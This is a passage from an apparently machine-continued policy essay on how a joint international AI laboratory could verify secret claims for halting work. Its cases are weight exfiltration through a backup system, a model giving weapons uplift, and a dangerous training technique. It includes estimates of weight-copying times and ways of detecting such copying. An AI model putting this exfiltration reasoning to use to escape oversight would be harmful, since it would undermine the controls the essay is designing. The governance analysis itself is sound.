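A claimant whose evidence is secret would need most of these tools in the same week, and in the right order. For example, the laboratory must copy its logs before C hears of the claim. Researchers have published plans for joint laboratories and for halting AI work, but none is known to cover a secret claim from the first warning to the final decision.

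### What published proposals provide

Most plans for a joint laboratory concentrate on stopping its own work from leaking. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes one international body with the sole right to train models above a certain size. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can. *Taking control* (2023) would give the consortium closed facilities, an isolated network, clearances and strict access policies. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, look to high-containment biology laboratories for operating rules, and discuss how to prevent leaks and respond to threats that emerge from the research. These measures mainly protect what the laboratory knows, but a halt claim may rest on something that one member knows and wants to keep from another.

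That problem would be severe in the laboratory that Goldstein and Salib recommend in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), because the two main rivals would both be inside it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) avoids some of the difficulty by choosing nine friendlier founders. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, are included partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, but the outline sets no evidence requirement for using them.

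*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed rules. The draft would ban large training runs worldwide, under a council that starts with the United States and China. Members would pass intelligence to a technical body that must protect state secrets and hide informants' identities. Inspectors could follow up "credible information" and tell the council only what is relevant to the agreement. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, and the technical body could hold closed sessions on the dispute.

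However, another clause requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. An American report on a secret Chinese project would therefore go to Beijing. This is hard to reconcile with Scher and colleagues' requirement that the body assure intelligence services that the risk to their methods is minimal. They mention supplier control as a practice the body might borrow, but the clause makes no exception for it. *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, part of an earlier version of the draft, has nearly the same rules on intelligence but lacks the clause. That version relied on a central inspectorate, whereas the later one leaves most of the checking to the two powers, so they need the data.

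### The steps in order

The procedure in the table is a proposal that combines tools from the earlier cases. No existing body uses it, and its time limits are guesses.

| When | What happens | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | The laboratory locks its saved copies and preserves its logs, then sends out A's notice | All members learn what A wants stopped, the kind of harm, its severity and how sure A is |
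| Day 1 | A grades each part of its file and gives the members the file's hash | The readers learn what the file contains and why A wants each part protected |
| Days 1 to 3 | Two cleared readers from outside countries study the file in a room A controls | The readers and a special advocate see the evidence, including any dissent |
| Day 3 | The readers settle a gist | The affected members learn enough to answer |
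| Days 3 to 6 | A neutral team repeats A's test, if there is one | All members learn the result |
| Day 7 | The readers publish a finding with a stated confidence | All members learn the conclusion |
| Afterwards | A keeps the sealed file until a date for audit | Auditors learn whether A described its evidence fairly |

For the first three days, the halt rests on A's word, which can justify only a brief one. On the third day, the readers must tell the members whether the file contains what the notice claims. If it does not, work resumes.

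When A grades a document, it should give a reason as well as a level, because the reason determines whether the readers should write a gist, ask a neutral team for a sealed test, or keep the number of readers small.

### C's staff are copying the model

Suppose A's informant reports that C's staff have begun sending the weights out through the backup system. Model weights can take up terabytes, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls copying them trivial for someone with unthrottled access. Two terabytes would take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit a second. Sending 100 gigabytes a night would take 20 nights and leave more traces.

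The lock therefore has to take effect before anybody considers A's reasons. A's request should trigger it automatically, and it should block large transfers by every member, including A. A need not name C in the notice yet. It can say that it fears somebody is removing the weights, puts the chance at 60 per cent, and wants the copies to stay locked. B, D and E learn that there may be a thief. If C is guilty, it learns that A noticed after the copying began.

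A grades the informant's report as dangerous to a person and reserves it for the readers. The procedure could then stall inside A's own government. CSIS (2025), an American think tank, says the US release system often bans sharing with foreigners by default, even when the information does not involve highly sensitive sources and methods. Officials in a similar system could spend the whole three days deciding whether to admit a foreign reader. To avoid this delay, A would need to approve the readers and the kinds of document they may see before it has a claim to make.

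The readers ask how the informant knows about the copying, and look for evidence that does not depend on the informant. They can compare the total data that left through the backup system with the transfers each member's staff had declared. Suppose 2.3 terabytes left in 20 nights and the declarations account for only 0.3. Any member can repeat this calculation from its own copy of the logs, so it supports the theft claim in some of the ways a repeatable test supports a claim about the model.

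The gist can now include A's belief that C's staff have been sending weights out through the backup system since the start of the month. C can respond by producing a work order or showing that the files were not weights. C learns that A knows the route, but A could have found it from the logs, so the disclosure does little to identify the informant.

The claim is much weaker if the logs are clean. C's engineer may have carried the weights out on a drive, or the informant may be wrong. The claim may then stall because no gist is both safe and specific.

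In either case, stopping the training run would not stop a theft. The members need to lock the saved copies and block exports, and once they trust those measures they can continue training. If two terabytes are unexplained, the readers might put the chance of copying at 85 per cent and add that a full account of the missing data would change their minds. That estimate would support a long block and a search of C's server. If the logs are clean, they might put the chance at 30 per cent. The members could still reasonably keep the block for some weeks, because it is far less disruptive than a halt, but they would have little reason to keep the run stopped.

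B may accept the readers' finding more readily than a private briefing from A, even if the briefing contains more. CSIS lists allies' fear that the United States will use intelligence to manipulate their decisions as one of the obstacles to sharing. After a year or so, auditors should read the file in A's room and report only their conclusion, because the informant may still be in danger.

### The model gives serious help with weapons

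For the second claim, suppose A's testers asked 40 science graduates to plan how to make a harmless chemical about as difficult to produce as a nerve agent. Of the 20 who could use the copy saved on the 9th, 12 wrote a plan that specialists considered workable, compared with two of the 20 without the model. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in its favour about once in 900 such trials.

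A can put almost all of this in its notice. It should hold back the prompts, which reveal its methods, and the successful plans, which somebody might adapt to a real weapon. C learns from the notice that the model is worth having for this purpose and that A tests for it. C would then want to query the model itself, so the lock also has to cover copies saved around the same time, since one saved on the 8th is probably almost as capable.

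The readers need to study only the design of the trial and a few of the 12 plans, chosen at random and printed on paper. The gist adds little to the notice. Because A involves no accusation, one advocate can represent all the affected members.

The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closer to the procedure here than for intelligence. Its technical body could pause a training run that showed worrying capabilities, run its own tests and tell officials which tests it had run. It could also give them a summary of the results, but would not have to. In the laboratory case, C should be entitled to the two success rates, because without them it could not challenge a claim that a test had found a danger.

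Lack of time is more likely than secrecy to hold up the check of this claim. A neutral team can put written questions to the copy overnight, but good answers show only that the model knows the chemistry. To learn whether it helps a beginner, the team must recruit another 40 people, plus specialists to judge their work, which would take weeks unless the laboratory kept volunteers ready. Even a good written plan would not show that a beginner could make the weapon. On day seven the readers might say they are 90 per cent confident that the copy knows enough to help and 60 per cent confident that a beginner could use that help.

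Such a finding would justify keeping the copies locked and pausing the run until the second trial ended. If that trial gave nine successes with the model and two without, the members would have good grounds for a longer halt, or for continuing only with a safeguard that had passed the same trial. If it gave four successes with the model and three without, the run should resume, unless the team then got a different result with A's exact test.

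C does not have to trust A at any point, and A loses little by making the claim. The sealed file is also less important here, although auditors should check whether A left out other trials that found nothing.

### A technique too dangerous to describe

The third claim concerns a discovery about training. Suppose A's scientists find a method that needs only one hundredth of the computing to produce an equally capable model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so the discovery would equal more than four years of progress. A group with 100 chips could do what used to take 10,000. Anyone who understood the idea could use it, and there would be no flaw to repair afterwards.

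Scientists have kept such secrets before. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts that before the Second World War physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld results that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. They could do this by not publishing their own work. A also has to stop the same discovery being made by its partners, who will want a reason to halt their work.

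A leaves the kind of harm out of its notice, but the list of work it wants stopped can still reveal the subject. If A asks to stop only one of the laboratory's 40 research projects, C knows where to look. A can hide which project matters by asking to stop all 40, but then the members lose every project to protect one idea.

Scher and colleagues would have each country set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries of this kind. The reports would then go to a research division with a representative from every member state. That may be the right way to enforce a ban on research, but it would give A's idea to the governments A is trying to keep it from.

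The readers can check that the method works before they learn what it is. A neutral team gives A's scientists empty computers in a sealed building and searches them for storage devices, because a model trained elsewhere would make any method appear to work. The scientists then train a small model in private. The team measures the computing they use and tests the model with questions written after the training ends. The members should hear only whether the demonstration succeeded, since C's engineers would guess from the measurements that the method saves computing.

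Even after a successful demonstration, the saving on a small model may shrink on a large one, and A may have asked to stop the wrong projects. Only someone who knows the method can judge whether A chose the right projects, so at least one reader has to learn it. The procedure cannot continue if A will not allow that.

A's partners also have a reason to distrust this claim that does not apply to the other two. A knows the method and they do not. If A uses it at home while the laboratory is halted, A gains the lead that a dishonest claimant would want. A reader who knows the method should therefore be able to inspect A's domestic training runs, and the audit should also cover them. If A refuses, the members should give its claim little weight even after a successful demonstration.

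C can answer almost nothing, because any gist that is safe to share would add nothing to the notice. The notice alone supports a pause of a few days. If the demonstration succeeds and A accepts the inspections, the evidence supports lasting restrictions on a small part of the research, but hardly an open-ended halt. The restrictions may need to last because this method could stay dangerous indefinitely, whereas a theft claim no longer justifies restrictions once the copies are secure, and a safeguard may resolve a claim about weapons.

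The members could instead let the reader who knows the method examine new experiments and refuse those that come too close. C might then propose 40 slightly different experiments and see which one the reader refuses. To prevent this, the reader would have to refuse some harmless experiments too. Even so, somebody outside the laboratory may find the same method next month, and the members could not judge how likely that is without knowing the method.

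### Two simpler rules

The members could agree to stop whenever one of them asks, without requiring evidence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar right in the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited the nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union. Either could withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Russia later suspended its part in a successor treaty over alleged American violations, without first having to persuade the United States that they had happened. But claiming a halt differs from leaving a treaty because it stops other people's work instead of freeing the state from a duty of its own.

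This rule invites false alarms and bluffs. With the figures from the probability example, 190 of A's 235 halts would stop safe work, and that share would probably rise once members saw how easy it was to obtain a halt. Open Nuclear Network warns that even the test ban treaty's clarification stage could attract vexatious requests. After enough false alarms, members might start to evade halts, including justified ones.

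A no-evidence rule would protect A's informant in the theft case, but the members might stop the training run and leave the backup system open, because nobody had told them what A feared. The rule is hardest to defend for the weapons finding, where A can easily supply good evidence. For the secret technique, it gives the same result as the longer procedure for the first few days and a worse one afterwards, since nobody would check whether A was using the technique at home. The rule makes most sense when a short delay would be fatal. Forethought proposes its kill switches mainly in case the United States seizes the data centres after creating AGI. In that case, the other founders could not wait a week for a finding.

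Under the opposite rule, a claimant must show all its evidence to every member. False claims would be harder to sustain, and C could respond to all the evidence. The main error would be that claimants stay silent about real dangers, because of the disclosure dilemma that Carnegie and Carson describe. The members could not measure this error, since they would never hear of the claims A decided not to make.

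Under full disclosure, A would have to choose between protecting its informant and protecting the weights in the theft case. It might instead ask for a routine audit of the logs and hope that the staff noticed the missing two terabytes. For the weapons finding, full disclosure would be quicker than the longer procedure and work nearly as well if the members exempted the successful plans from disclosure. The only secret A would lose is its test design. For the secret technique, disclosure would cause the harm itself by giving five governments a cheap way to train dangerous models.

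Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China everything the technical body holds because they think each will insist on verification based on its own analysis. A and C might likewise refuse to rely on readers from other countries, however carefully the members chose them. They could still settle the weapons claim, because C can examine the result itself, but they could not settle the theft claim that way, because the informant is safe only while C has not read the report.
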